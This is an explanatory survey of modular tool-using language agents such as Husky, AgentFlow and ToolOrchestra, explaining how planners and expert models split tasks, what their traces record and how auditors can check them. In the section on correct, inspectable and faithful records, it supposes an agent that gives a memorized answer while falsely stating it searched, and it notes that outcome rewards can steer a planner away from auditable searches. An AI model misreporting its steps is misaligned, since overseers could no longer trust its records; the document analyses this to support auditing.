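# Modular tool-using language agents: how a planner and expert models divide a task, and what that lets an auditor check

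## What a modular tool-using agent is

A modular tool-using agent is a program that works through a task in steps and divides the work among several language models. One model, the planner, writes down what to do next. The others, called expert models, each carry out one kind of step, such as writing code or wording a search query. People usually build agents this way to improve accuracy or reduce cost. The design also helps anyone checking the agent's work, because the models pass steps to each other in writing and a log can keep that text. It is harder to tell whether the log can be trusted, since a readable record can still be wrong about how the agent reached its answer.

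*HUSKY* (Kim, Paranjape and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent of this kind, Husky, and a question that suits it: on a map where 1 inch stands for 100 square miles, how many square inches larger is Texas than Washington, to the nearest whole number? (The scale mixes a length with an area, but it makes sense if each square inch of map covers 100 square miles.) The arithmetic is easy, but the question doesn't give the two states' areas, so an agent has to find them before it can calculate.

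### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units, that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between the model's units to reduce its mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning is further training on examples chosen for one purpose, as when developers train a general model on radiological images. Two parts of an agent can therefore start as the same model and be fine-tuned for different jobs. In one version of Husky, which Kim and colleagues built, the planner and three of the expert models all started as Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta.

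A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A model that responds immediately answers "a sugar cube", while one that first considers pencils, coffee beans and candles in writing settles on the coffee bean.

Written reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and language models also make arithmetic mistakes. Tool calls can help with both problems. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software recognises the request, runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model can write "search" with the name of a Wikipedia article in brackets, and the software returns the article's first five sentences.

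An agent is a model, or several, that uses such calls to pursue a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word only for an AI that can make plans, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, and it warns that other authors use the term differently. Husky is a modest example because, although it plans and responds to results, it interacts with the outside world only by searching the web and running small programs.

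In a single-model agent, one model reasons, calls the tools and reads their results in one context (the text it works from). For the map question, it would write out its reasoning, look up Texas, read the result, look up Washington and do the arithmetic. A modular agent's planner would write only that the next step is to find the area of Texas, and attach a tool tag, here [search], that sends the step to the model that writes search queries.

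In *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against the "monolithic" design, in which one model is trained to do everything. They argue that this training becomes less stable as tasks lengthen and tools multiply, and that the trained model copes poorly with unfamiliar tasks and tools. They also acknowledge that most modular systems join ready-made models with hand-written rules and prompts, so the parts have not been trained to work together.

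For an auditor, modular and single-model agents differ less than it sounds, since a single-model agent can keep a log too. But in the modular design, the planner's sentence is part of the next model's input, so it is more than a description of work happening elsewhere.

### From STRIPS to Husky

Programs separated planning from execution long before language models existed. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. The program described the world as a set of logical formulas, such as "the robot is at *a*" and "box B is at *b*" (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971, *STRIPS*). It had a fixed set of actions, called operators, each with a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list to add. To push a box from *m* to *n*, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. After the push, the program deletes the two formulas that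 place them at *m* and adds two that place them at *n*.

STRIPS then searched for a sequence of operators leading to a world in which it could prove the goal. It first tried to prove the goal from the current formulas. When the proof failed, it searched for an operator whose added formulas would let the proof go further, and made that operator's precondition a new subgoal.

The design separated proving things about a given state of the world from searching through possible states. In *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the journal article, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) attribute "gross inefficiency" to an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which combined both tasks in a single search for a proof. The design also separated each operator from its action routine. Applying the operator for pushing changes some formulas in the planner's description of the world, but a box moves only when the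 routine runs.

That gap caused trouble as soon as Shakey moved, because the real outcome of a step often differed from the planned one. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the remedy, a separate execution monitor. For each point in the plan, the monitor worked out which formulas had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, it checked whether the goal was already true. If not, it searched backward from the end of the plan for a point whose conditions held and resumed there. If it found no such point, it called for a new plan. The monitor made no allowance for faulty sensor readings. An agent that accepts whatever a search engine returns is open to the same kind of error.

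Kim and colleagues describe Husky as a "modern, LLM-based reformulation" of planners like STRIPS. Both choose from a fixed list of actions and update a description of progress until they reach an end state. But STRIPS defines each action's conditions and effects in logic, so a program can prove whether a given step was allowed. Husky's tool tags have no such conditions. The planner picks the tag that its training has made likely, and an auditor has to judge a sentence of English without a formal rule to check it against.

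ReAct, by Yao and colleagues, is one of several ways to get language models to use tools. It prompts a single model with a few worked examples to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought changes only the model's own context, an action goes to a tool, and an observation is what the tool returns. A reader can therefore tell which text came from the model and which came from outside it.

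In ReAct, the model rereads the instructions, the examples and everything so far each time a tool returns a result. In a run of *k* steps, it reads the text of step *j* another *k* − *j* times, so the total amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Two systems from 2023 avoid this by writing the whole plan before any tool runs.

In *Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the plan is a list of module names. For a question about an advertisement, the list might be "text detector, knowledge retrieval, solution generator, answer generator". The modules run in that order, and each takes as input the question and a store of what earlier modules found. Chameleon thus separates choosing and ordering the tools from running them. The list does not specify what each module should do, so the module infers this from the question and the store.

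*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a fuller plan and separates reasoning from observation. Its Planner writes an instruction for every step and a placeholder for every expected result. For the map question, before any tool is called, it could list the area of Texas as evidence 1, the area of Washington as evidence 2, and a calculation on both as evidence 3. Workers then call the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a Solver reads the plans and evidence together and writes the answer.

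A plan of this kind can't be changed in response to what the tools return. If the search for Washington returns the area of the city, the calculation uses that figure anyway. Xu and colleagues found that telling the Solver to use the plans and evidence "with caution" improved results, partly, they think, because the Solver could make up for earlier failures. But this makes auditing harder, since a Solver that is free to set the evidence aside may give an answer that depends little on it.

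*Agent Lumos* (Yin, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) describes Lumos, an agent with one model trained to decide what to achieve and another trained to decide how. The first, the planning module, writes subgoals in plain language, such as finding out when the actor Lowell Sherman lived. The second, the grounding module, turns each subgoal into commands, such as fetching the encyclopedia entry and then querying it with this question. An execution module, an ordinary program, runs the commands. Lumos has a one-pass version, which writes all its subgoals at the start, and an iterative version, which writes each subgoal after receiving the results of the earlier ones. The iterative planner receives past subgoals and their results but not the commands, so a badly worded command can affect the planner only through the result it produces.

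Husky also works iteratively but divides execution further. Lumos uses a single grounding module for all tools, while Husky has a separate expert model for each of four kinds of step, tagged [code], [math], [search] and [commonsense]. Its planner, which Kim and colleagues call the action generator, reads the solution history (the list of steps and outputs so far), then writes the next step and its tag together. The code and search models write input for a code interpreter or search engine. The math and commonsense models write the output themselves, so an auditor has no outside tool's result to compare it with.

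AgentFlow, a later system by Li and colleagues, has a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer. After each tool result, the verifier checks whether the result is valid and whether the agent has enough information to answer the question. Shakey's monitor had a similar job, but it tested formulas, while AgentFlow's verifier relies on a language model's judgment.

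### Correct, inspectable, faithful

The people who build these agents tend to praise the records the agents leave. Yao and colleagues call ReAct's runs interpretable, Lu and colleagues write that Chameleon's plans are easy to understand and debug, and Li and colleagues say AgentFlow's memory provides transparency. These claims involve three separate properties, so it is easy to read too much into them.

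An answer is *correct* if it is true, which here means that the agent gives the right number of square inches. A run is *inspectable* to the extent that a person or program can check, from the stored record, what the agent did and where it went wrong. Here the record holds the query about Texas, the figure that came back and the code that used it. A record is *faithful* if the steps in it are the ones that produced the answer, which here means that the recorded areas are the ones used in the calculation.

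An agent can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the map question was in its training data, and it outputs the memorized number with one line saying that it looked up both areas. The answer is correct, but the agent ran no search, so the line is false and there is no query or figure to check.

Suppose the agent stores every query, every search result and all of its code, but the planner then gives a wrong number as its final answer, one that does not match the code's output. The run is inspectable because anyone can go through the steps and find the mismatch, even though the answer is wrong and the recorded calculation did not produce it.

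Finally, an agent might use the area of the wrong Washington and record only that it subtracted one area from the other and applied the scale. The record is faithful because the agent did exactly that, but it leaves out the figures, so nobody can find out why the answer is wrong.

Yao and colleagues read 200 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They took 50 runs with right answers and 50 with wrong ones from ReAct, and the same from a model using only a chain of thought. Among the right answers, 6% of ReAct's and 14% of the chain-of-thought model's rested on invented facts or reasoning. Those are only 3 and 7 runs, so the gap between the two methods is uncertain, but they show that a right answer doesn't guarantee that the recorded steps before it are sound.

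Of the ReAct answers marked wrong, the readers attributed 47% to bad reasoning and 23% to searches that found nothing useful, which they could do only because they had the runs to read. Another 29% were right but did not match the answer key closely enough, since a benchmark score measures agreement with the key.

Reading an agent's thoughts cannot settle whether they are faithful, because even if a thought is true, sensible and well placed, the model might have acted the same way without it. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's performance in tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. This finding concerns performance over many tasks and does not show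 that any given thought had no effect. But it gives some reason to doubt Yao and colleagues' suggestion that people could read the thoughts to learn the basis of the model's decisions, which now needs evidence of its own.

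## How the planner and the expert models take turns

What an auditor can learn from a run depends on which text passes between the models and how much of it the program keeps. In Husky, a short program controls both, which Kim and colleagues give as a 21-line algorithm. Here, *x* is the question and *h* is the solution history. In each round, the planner writes a step *s* and a tool tag *t*. For some tags, an expert model then writes code *c* or a search query *q*, and a tool returns a raw result *e*. The round ends with an output *o*, which states in words what the step found.

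### The loop

The program starts with an empty history and a counter at zero. It gives the planner *x*, *h*, and a standing instruction to judge whether the history already answers the question. If it doesn't, the planner must choose a tool and write the next step, without repeating one already in the history. The reply is a single line, such as "[search] Find the area of Texas in square miles." The tag comes first and a language model writes from left to right, so the planner chooses the tool before it words the step.

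The program then reads the tag and follows one of four branches.

| Tag *t* | What the expert model writes | What the tool returns | Where the output *o* comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| [code] | code *c*, from *x*, *h* and *s* | *e*, from running *c* in Python | the rewriter, from *x*, *s*, *c* and *e* |
| [search] | query *q*, from *x*, *h* and *s* | *e*, from a Google search for *q* | the rewriter, from *s* and *e* only |
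| [math] | the output itself | no tool | the math model, from *x*, *h* and *s* |
| [commonsense] | the output itself | no tool | the commonsense model, from *x*, *h* and *s* |

All four expert models read the question, the history and the current step. After a search, the rewriter receives only the step and the raw result, without the question, the history or the query that produced the result.

The code interpreter runs Python 3.9 with a standard set of libraries for mathematics, dates and solving equations. The program rounds decimals to four places before the rewriter receives a result, so a computed value of 0.00004 arrives as zero. The search tool returns the snippet in Google's answer box if there is one, and otherwise the title and snippet of the top result. It does not open the page the snippet comes from.

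Kim and colleagues use one general model, which they did not fine-tune, for the commonsense steps and all the rewriting. They run it at a temperature of 0.3 and the other models at 0. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 a model always picks the most likely one. Repeating a run could therefore produce different sentences where tool results enter the history.

At the end of the round, the program adds *s* and *o* to the history, adds one to the counter and calls the planner again. It leaves the tag, the code, the query and the raw result out of the history. The planner's input therefore doesn't show whether the figure in "The area of Texas is 268,597 square miles" came from Google or from the commonsense model's memory. An auditor needs to know this, so the program has to save the omitted items separately, as part of the trace.

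The loop should end when the planner writes a fifth tag, [finish], followed by the answer, which the program extracts. Kim and colleagues also limit the loop to ten iterations. The printed algorithm mistakenly puts the line that extracts the answer inside the loop, which continues only while the planner's reply is not [finish]. At temperature 0 the planner gives the same reply to the same text, so the program would leave the loop without reaching that line. In the accompanying description, which is clearer, the planner returns the answer and the process stops. A working program presumably calls the planner once per round and checks that reply for [finish].

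Neither the algorithm nor the description specifies an answer for a run that reaches the limit without [finish]. An auditor should count such a run as unfinished, because the planner may have looped even though no individual step was wrong.

### The map question from start to finish

The planner writes three working steps for the question about Texas and Washington and then stops. The queries and the line of code in the trace below are illustrations, and the rest follows the run that Kim and colleagues describe.

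| Step *s* | Tag *t* | Query *q* or code *c* | Raw result *e* | Output *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the area of Texas in square miles. | [search] | area of Texas in square miles | 268,597 square miles | The area of Texas is 268,597 square miles. |
| Find the area of Washington in square miles. | [search] | area of Washington state in square miles | 71,362 square miles | The area of Washington is 71,362 square miles. |
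| Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map. | [code] | `print(round((268597 - 71362) / 100))` | 1972 | Texas will be 1,972 square inches larger than Washington on this map. |
| The answer is 1,972. | [finish] | none | none | none |

The states differ by 197,235 square miles. At 100 square miles to the square inch, that is 1,972.35 square inches, which rounds to 1,972.

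This short run takes ten calls to language models: four to the planner, two to the query writer, one to the code writer and three to the rewriter. The program also makes two searches and runs one piece of code. The models have to run one at a time, because the planner's next input includes each step's output.

The third step shows why an expert model needs all three of its inputs. The step is to find a difference "on the map", but it includes no numbers, so the code writer has to take the two areas from the history and the scale from the question. The rewriter also needs the question, because neither the step nor the result, 1972, includes the unit, square inches.

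After a search, the rewriter has no such help. The query writer can see that the question compares Washington with Texas, and can add the word "state" to its query. The rewriter reads only "Find the area of Washington in square miles" and whatever snippet came back, so it has less to go on if the snippet describes the city. (A later section deals with errors of this kind.)

Google returns the figure 268,597 in a snippet. The rewriter, a language model, copies it into a sentence, which the program adds to the history. The code writer, also a language model, then copies the figure into the code that Python runs. The trace records each copy, so an auditor can compare them.

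The interpreter receives only the code for the current step, so the code has to contain every value it uses. The code writer learned to do this from examples by OpenAI's GPT-4, a larger model that Kim and colleagues had told to copy earlier values into each new snippet. Anyone can therefore rerun the third step alone and see which areas went into it. Code that relied on variables from earlier steps would be shorter, but a reader would have to reconstruct those steps first.

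### Which tag for which step

The planner's instruction describes what each tag is for. [code] is for calculations with fractions, decimals or numbers of at least 100, for counting or averaging long lists, and for dates. [math] is for setting up and rearranging equations, working through cases and other abstract reasoning. [search] is for retrieving specific knowledge from the web. [commonsense] is for relatively simple steps, such as comparing two numbers or recalling a widely known fact. The map question's third step belongs under [code] because its numbers are large.

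The [code] tag is useful because Python does exactly the calculation that the code describes, and an auditor can repeat it. But the result is only as good as the reasoning behind the code, and much of mathematics consists of that reasoning. A separate [math] tag lets developers use a model that specializes in mathematical reasoning. To test how much this matters, Kim and colleagues replaced only the math model in Husky. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Husky answered 49% correctly when its math model was built on Tulu 2 7B, 68% when it was built on Llama 3 8B and 78% when it was built on DeepSeekMath 7B. The three base models are of similar size, but only DeepSeekMath specializes in mathematics.

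Kim and colleagues print an example solution that uses both the [math] and [code] tags. The question asks for the sum of all integers *x* for which |*x*| + 1 > 7 and |*x* + 1| ≤ 7. In a [math] step, the model combined the two conditions wrongly and got the range −8 to 6. A second [math] step listed the fifteen integers in that range, and a [code] step added them up to get −15. Only −8 and −7 meet both conditions, but the thirteen extra integers, from −6 to 6, add up to zero, so the answer is still right. Python added the list correctly, but no tool had checked the step that the list came from.

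The output of the [math] step in that run includes the model's working, so an auditor who knows some algebra can find the mistake.

The planner does not always follow the division between the two tags, and the program does not enforce it. In another printed run, the question is how much zinc to add to 10 kg of aluminum so that the mixture melts halfway between the melting points of the two metals, assuming that the melting point varies in proportion to weight. Two searches returned melting points of 660 and 419.5 degrees Celsius. The planner then sent both calculations to the math model, although they involved decimals and numbers well over 100. The model correctly calculated a target of 539.75 degrees and an answer of 10 kg of zinc.

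The boundary between [search] and [commonsense] is less clear, because it depends on which facts a model can produce without searching. Many language models could probably give the area of Texas unaided. A search adds a query and a rewriting step, and it returns a single snippet that may not contain the fact. But it leaves the query and snippet in the trace, while an answer given without a search leaves only the claim. That record is a good reason to search for exact figures even when the model would probably be right.

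Kim and colleagues gave the [commonsense] model no special training so that it could also handle any step that the other tags don't cover, including reading a value from a table in the question. An auditor therefore learns little from the tag about how to check a step. The auditor can check a value from a table against the table, but has to look up a recalled fact independently.

### One step at a time or the whole plan first

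Husky's planner writes one step and waits for its output before writing the next, so it can adapt to unexpected results. In one demonstration that Kim and colleagues used to generate training data, the question is which film stars Morgan Freeman, Robert De Niro and the producer of *Flatliners*. A search finds three producers. The agent looks for a film with one of them, Rick Bieber, and finds none. It then tries another, Michael Douglas, and finds *Last Vegas*.

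A planner like ReWOO's, which writes the whole plan before any tool runs, could leave a placeholder for "the producer". But it could hardly plan the second attempt, because the need for it appears only after the first attempt fails. For the map question, the Washington search doesn't depend on the Texas search, so a full plan would work just as well if both searches succeeded. With a full plan, the program could also run the two searches at once, while Husky runs them one after the other.

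Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of planning on more equal terms than usual. They ran ReAct, ReWOO and Chameleon, all with the same 7-billion-parameter model as planner. They also sent each agent's tool calls to Husky's own expert models, so that differences in the tools would not affect the result. These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions:

| Agent | Planning | GSM8K (word problems) | MATH (competition problems) | HotpotQA (facts from several passages) |
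|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | step by step | 55.4 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| ReWOO | one pass | 52.2 | 28.7 | 22.1 |
| Chameleon | one pass | 64.4 | 30.3 | 24.8 |

Chameleon did clearly better than ReAct on the mathematics, which fits an earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that planning in one pass suits mathematical tasks. The three agents were close together on HotpotQA, where step-by-step planning might be expected to help most. The agents also differed in their prompts, so planning may not explain all of the gaps. Husky plans step by step and scored higher than all three, but only its planner had been fine-tuned for the job, so its scores can't show which way of planning is better.

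A full plan lets an auditor compare the planned steps with what happened, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. A Husky trace doesn't show whether the planner had already planned the subtraction when it searched for Texas, but it does include the exact history the planner was given when it wrote each step.

### A separate verifier and a fuller memory

Husky's planner both chooses the next step and judges whether the question has been answered. In AgentFlow, Li and colleagues give the judging to a separate module, the verifier. The planner reads the question, the available tools and the earlier actions, then writes a justification, a sub-goal, the name of a tool and any context the tool will need. The executor turns this into a command, and the program runs it. The verifier then reads the question and the memory, AgentFlow's version of the history, and ends its reply with "STOP" or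 "CONTINUE". After "STOP", a generator writes the final answer.

On the map question, the verifier should write "CONTINUE" after the search for Texas, because the area of Washington is still missing, and "STOP" only after the calculation. Its instruction also tells it to look for contradictions between steps and for information that a model may have made up, so in principle it could catch an implausible area before the calculation. However, Li and colleagues built all four modules on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the verifier may be prone to the same mistakes as the modules it checks.

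The executor receives less than Husky's expert models do. It gets the question, the sub-goal, the tool's description and the context that the planner wrote, but not the earlier steps. The planner must therefore copy both areas into the context for the calculation. If the wrong area appears in the command, an auditor can compare the command with the context to see which module introduced the error.

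But the auditor needs the context to do this, and the memory does not seem to keep it. The program uses pattern matching to pull certain parts out of each module's reply. The sample memory entry that Li and colleagues print has fields for the tool's name, the sub-goal, the command, the result and the verifier's assessment, but none for the planner's context or justification. A full trace would also have to store the planner's complete reply.

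In other respects, AgentFlow's memory holds more than Husky's history. It records which tool ran and with what command, and it stores each tool's result without passing it through a rewriter. This is useful for calculations because the Python tool writes code from a request in words and returns the code with the result and any error message, so the planner and the verifier can read all of it.

The gain is smaller for searches, because AgentFlow's search tools rewrite what they find before returning it. The Google tool summarizes several results, and another tool summarizes a given web page. The stored "result" for Texas would therefore be a summary, and an auditor who wanted to see what Google had returned would need a separate log from the search tool.

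The generator's reply begins with a short account of how each action contributed to the answer. This account may be the most readable part of the record, but the generator writes it afterward from the memory. Because it summarizes the evidence without adding to it, an auditor should start with the memory entries.

AgentFlow also differs at the turn limit, where the generator writes an answer from whatever the memory contains. Every run therefore ends with an answer, including runs in which the verifier's last output was "CONTINUE". An auditor can easily find these runs and should be more suspicious of their answers.

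Li and colleagues tried limits of 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns on four benchmarks and got the best results with 10 on all of them. With that limit, most runs stopped well before the tenth turn. The average was 4.4 turns on 2Wiki, whose questions combine several facts from Wikipedia, and 1.9 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

### Fixed tags or descriptions of tools

Husky's planner learns its four tool tags in training, so a new tool would need a new tag and new training examples. AgentFlow instead puts descriptions of the tools into the planner's prompt. Each description covers what the tool does, its input type, output and limits, and how best to use it. According to the Python tool's description, the code cannot import any libraries and the request must contain all the numbers. AgentFlow's nearest equivalent to Husky's [commonsense] model is a tool called Base Generator, whose description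 includes a warning that it may give "hallucinated or incorrect responses". Husky's instruction to the planner includes no such warning about the [commonsense] tag.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to other language models, which its planner can call in the same way as a search engine. The planner, Orchestrator, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and many of the models it can call are much larger. It reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the reply, repeating this for up to 50 turns. In the paper's tests, it could use web search, a local document search and Python, and could call other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, for coding, mathematics and general questions.

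This design falls between a modular agent and a single-model one. The planner's reasoning, its calls and the replies all go into one context, and nothing rewrites a tool's reply before the planner reads it. But another model may do most of the work. On the map question, Orchestrator could make two searches and run one line of Python, and the trace would look much like Husky's. It could also send the entire question to GPT-5. The trace would then hold one request and one reply, and an auditor would know only what the reply explained about how GPT-5 got the answer.

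Each tool in ToolOrchestra has a name, a description and a list of typed parameters. The types specify what kind of value the planner must supply, so a program can reject a malformed call before anything runs. Types are weaker than the preconditions in STRIPS because a program can't use them to check whether a call makes sense at that point in the task.

The descriptions of the models are less reliable than the parameter types. To produce each one, Su and colleagues ran the model on ten randomly chosen training tasks and had another language model describe its strengths and weaknesses. According to its description, for example, Qwen3-32B has strong knowledge of biology but trouble with exact chemical names. Ten tasks are little evidence for such a detailed profile. If a description is wrong, the planner may make a poor choice that looks sensible in the trace.

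A planner with a list of tools won't necessarily make a balanced choice among them. In a pilot study, Su and colleagues asked two ready-made models to act as planners on 300 difficult exam questions, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the task to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 called either itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, in 98%. Su and colleagues therefore trained a model specifically to be the planner.

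The trained planner spread its calls more widely, but it didn't divide them the way Husky's tags do. Over three benchmarks, Orchestrator averaged 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B, but only about 0.1 to the two specialist mathematics models combined. These counts don't separate the jobs that each model did, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also wrote code. Still, they suggest that when strong general models are available, a planner chooses less by the kind of step and more by the model's strength and price.

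Descriptions make it easier to change the tools. Su and colleagues replaced the callable models with a set that Orchestrator was not trained with, and wrote descriptions for them in the same way. On FRAMES, a set of questions that each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, Orchestrator's score fell only from 76.3 to 73.8. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, it fell from 80.2 to 48.8. Part of that drop probably comes from the replacement models, since GPT-5's score as planner also fell, from 62.3 to 44.8. Orchestrator still scored higher than every other planner in the comparison.

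Husky's tags form a short, closed list, so an auditor can easily pick out all the [code] steps from thousands of runs and execute them again. When the planner instead chooses tools from descriptions, the same tool name can refer to a different model or have a reworded description from one month to the next. To judge whether a choice was reasonable, an auditor needs the exact descriptions the planner received, so the trace should include a copy.

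## Training the planner and the expert models

A planner's training largely determines how much it puts into one step and which tools it prefers. In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, a model learns to reproduce example text, often written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a training program makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Husky's models learned by imitation, while the planners of AgentFlow and ToolOrchestra learned by reinforcement. In all three systems, the main test is whether the whole run succeeded, so an auditor can't assume that training also taught the planner to take sound steps.

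### Husky's examples from GPT-4

Husky was a new kind of agent, so no training examples existed for it. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write them, with questions from nine existing datasets and 1,350 of their own. GPT-4 did the work of all of Husky's models in this process. Given a few worked examples, it wrote a step, chose a tool tag, and wrote the code, query or reasoning for that step. If there was code or a query, a program ran it, and GPT-4 turned the raw result into a sentence before moving on.

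The tags GPT-4 could choose from depended on the dataset. It had [code] and [math] for mathematics, [code] and [commonsense] for questions about tables, and [search], [code] and [commonsense] for factual questions. It had all four tags only for questions that mix fact-finding with calculation, like the one about the map. Husky's planner always has all four, but it may have learned from this data to choose by the kind of question as well as the kind of step.

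Kim and colleagues then compared each final answer with the answer key and dropped the solutions that disagreed, which left 35,137 of 51,461 (68%). They kept 99% of the solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K but only 46% for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, so the planner was trained on fewer examples of the searches that were hard for GPT-4. They kept all 1,350 solutions to the new questions. However, they had labeled the answers to these questions automatically, and people checked only the test questions, so the 100% rate is probably weak evidence of how well GPT-4 did.

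A program then split each surviving solution into training examples. The table shows how this would work for the map question, which is only an illustration because Kim and colleagues kept the areas of states, among other topics, for testing. Each input also begins with the model's standing instruction.

| Model in training | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| planner | the question | [search] Find the area of Texas in square miles. |
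| query model | the question and the Texas step | area of Texas in square miles |
| planner | the question, the Texas step and its output | [search] Find the area of Washington in square miles. |
| query model | the same, plus the Washington step | area of Washington state in square miles |
| planner | the question and both steps with their outputs | [code] Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map. |
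| code model | the same, plus the step about the difference | `print(round((268597 - 71362) / 100))` |
| planner | the question and all three steps with their outputs | [finish] The answer is 1,972. |

In this example, one solution gives seven training examples: four for the planner, two for the query model and one for the code model. The rewriter is not trained, so the sentence "The area of Texas is 268,597 square miles" appears only in inputs, and no model learns to write it.

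The cutting also means that Husky's planner has to write each tag before its step. GPT-4 wrote the step first, so it could base the tag on the finished sentence.

In total, the solutions gave about 110,000 examples for the planner, 44,000 for the code model, 30,000 for the math model and 22,000 for the query model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately, with three passes over its examples. If the input is *x* and the target consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

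−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token of the target, given everything before it. The tag has no extra weight in the sum, so predicting [search] instead of [code] counts as one badly predicted token, like an odd choice of verb, although it would send the step to the wrong model.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether one planner should learn every kind of task. They trained separate planners on numerical, tabular and knowledge questions and compared them with a joint planner trained on all three. The joint planner did about as well on mathematics and about one point worse on the two knowledge benchmarks. On tables, it was 6.6 points better on one benchmark and 2.7 points worse on the other. Using a single planner therefore sacrifices little performance, and developers don't have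 to sort questions by kind before a run.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Kim and colleagues removed code that would not compile, and otherwise filtered solutions only by whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a poor step or tag therefore stays in the data if its answer is right.

One of their printed solutions has such a step. The question is how much longer Marcedes Lewis's longest touchdown was than his shortest in a football game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Jacksonville Jaguars. The first search returned a snippet dated November 1, 2010, and GPT-4 recorded that as the date of the game, which took place on October 31. It used the wrong date in its next query. Google found the right game anyway, and the code correctly subtracted 9 yards from 42 to get 33.

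This error probably does little harm in training, since a query model should copy dates from the history. A mistake in a [math] step would matter more. Husky's earlier run, which got −15 from the wrong set of integers, comes from testing, but a training solution like it would pass the filter, and the math model would then be trained to produce the false range from −8 to 6.

Faulty solutions are more likely to pass the filter by chance when the questions are yes-or-no. StrategyQA, a dataset of such questions, contributed 1,603 solutions, of which the filter removed 324. If faulty reasoning led to "yes" or "no" at random, about 324 more faulty solutions would have passed, roughly a quarter of the 1,279 that remained. GPT-4's errors were surely not random, so this is only a rough estimate.

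Poorly chosen tags pass just as easily. In one printed example for the planner, the next step is to find the area of a triangle with base 5 and height 7. The target tag is [math], but the area is 17.5, and the instruction in the same example assigns decimals to [code].

The planner also learns how large a step should be. In a printed example for the math model, a single step solves an entire problem about complex numbers. An auditor of a similar Husky run would find one long piece of reasoning under one tag. The filter does not favor solutions with smaller steps that are easier to check.

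### AgentFlow's reward for the final answer

Li and colleagues object to training on stored solutions because the student learns only from histories its teacher produced, but in use it must continue from its own mistakes and from whatever the other modules return. So they train AgentFlow's planner inside the running system. The executor, verifier and generator take part in every run but stay fixed.

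For each training question, the system makes eight attempts of at most three turns. The planner chooses its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ. GPT-4o compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Every turn in the attempt receives that reward.

The training method, Flow-GRPO, adapts an existing algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each attempt against the others on the same question. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G, the advantage is

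*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)) / standard deviation(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)

A positive advantage makes the planner's words in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The table shows an invented group of four attempts at the map question.

| Attempt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for Texas | search for Washington state | correct calculation | 1 | +0.58 |
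| 2 | search for Texas | search for Washington state | correct calculation | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | recall Texas from memory | recall Washington from memory | correct calculation | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | search for Texas | search that returns Washington, D.C. | calculation with the wrong area | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.

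The search for Texas worked in all three attempts that used it, but its advantages add up to 0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73 ≈ −0.58 because a later search went wrong in one of them. Recalling the area from memory gets +0.58, so training on this group makes the planner search less. Over thousands of questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out if searching leads to more right answers. But if memory and search do equally well, the reward doesn't favor searching, even though a search is easier to audit.

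The planner learns from a group of attempts at a question only when some are right and others are wrong. If all are right or all are wrong, no attempt is better than another for the planner to learn from.

Two limits keep the planner from changing too fast. Once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction in the favored direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the planner's output diverges from that of a fixed reference model.

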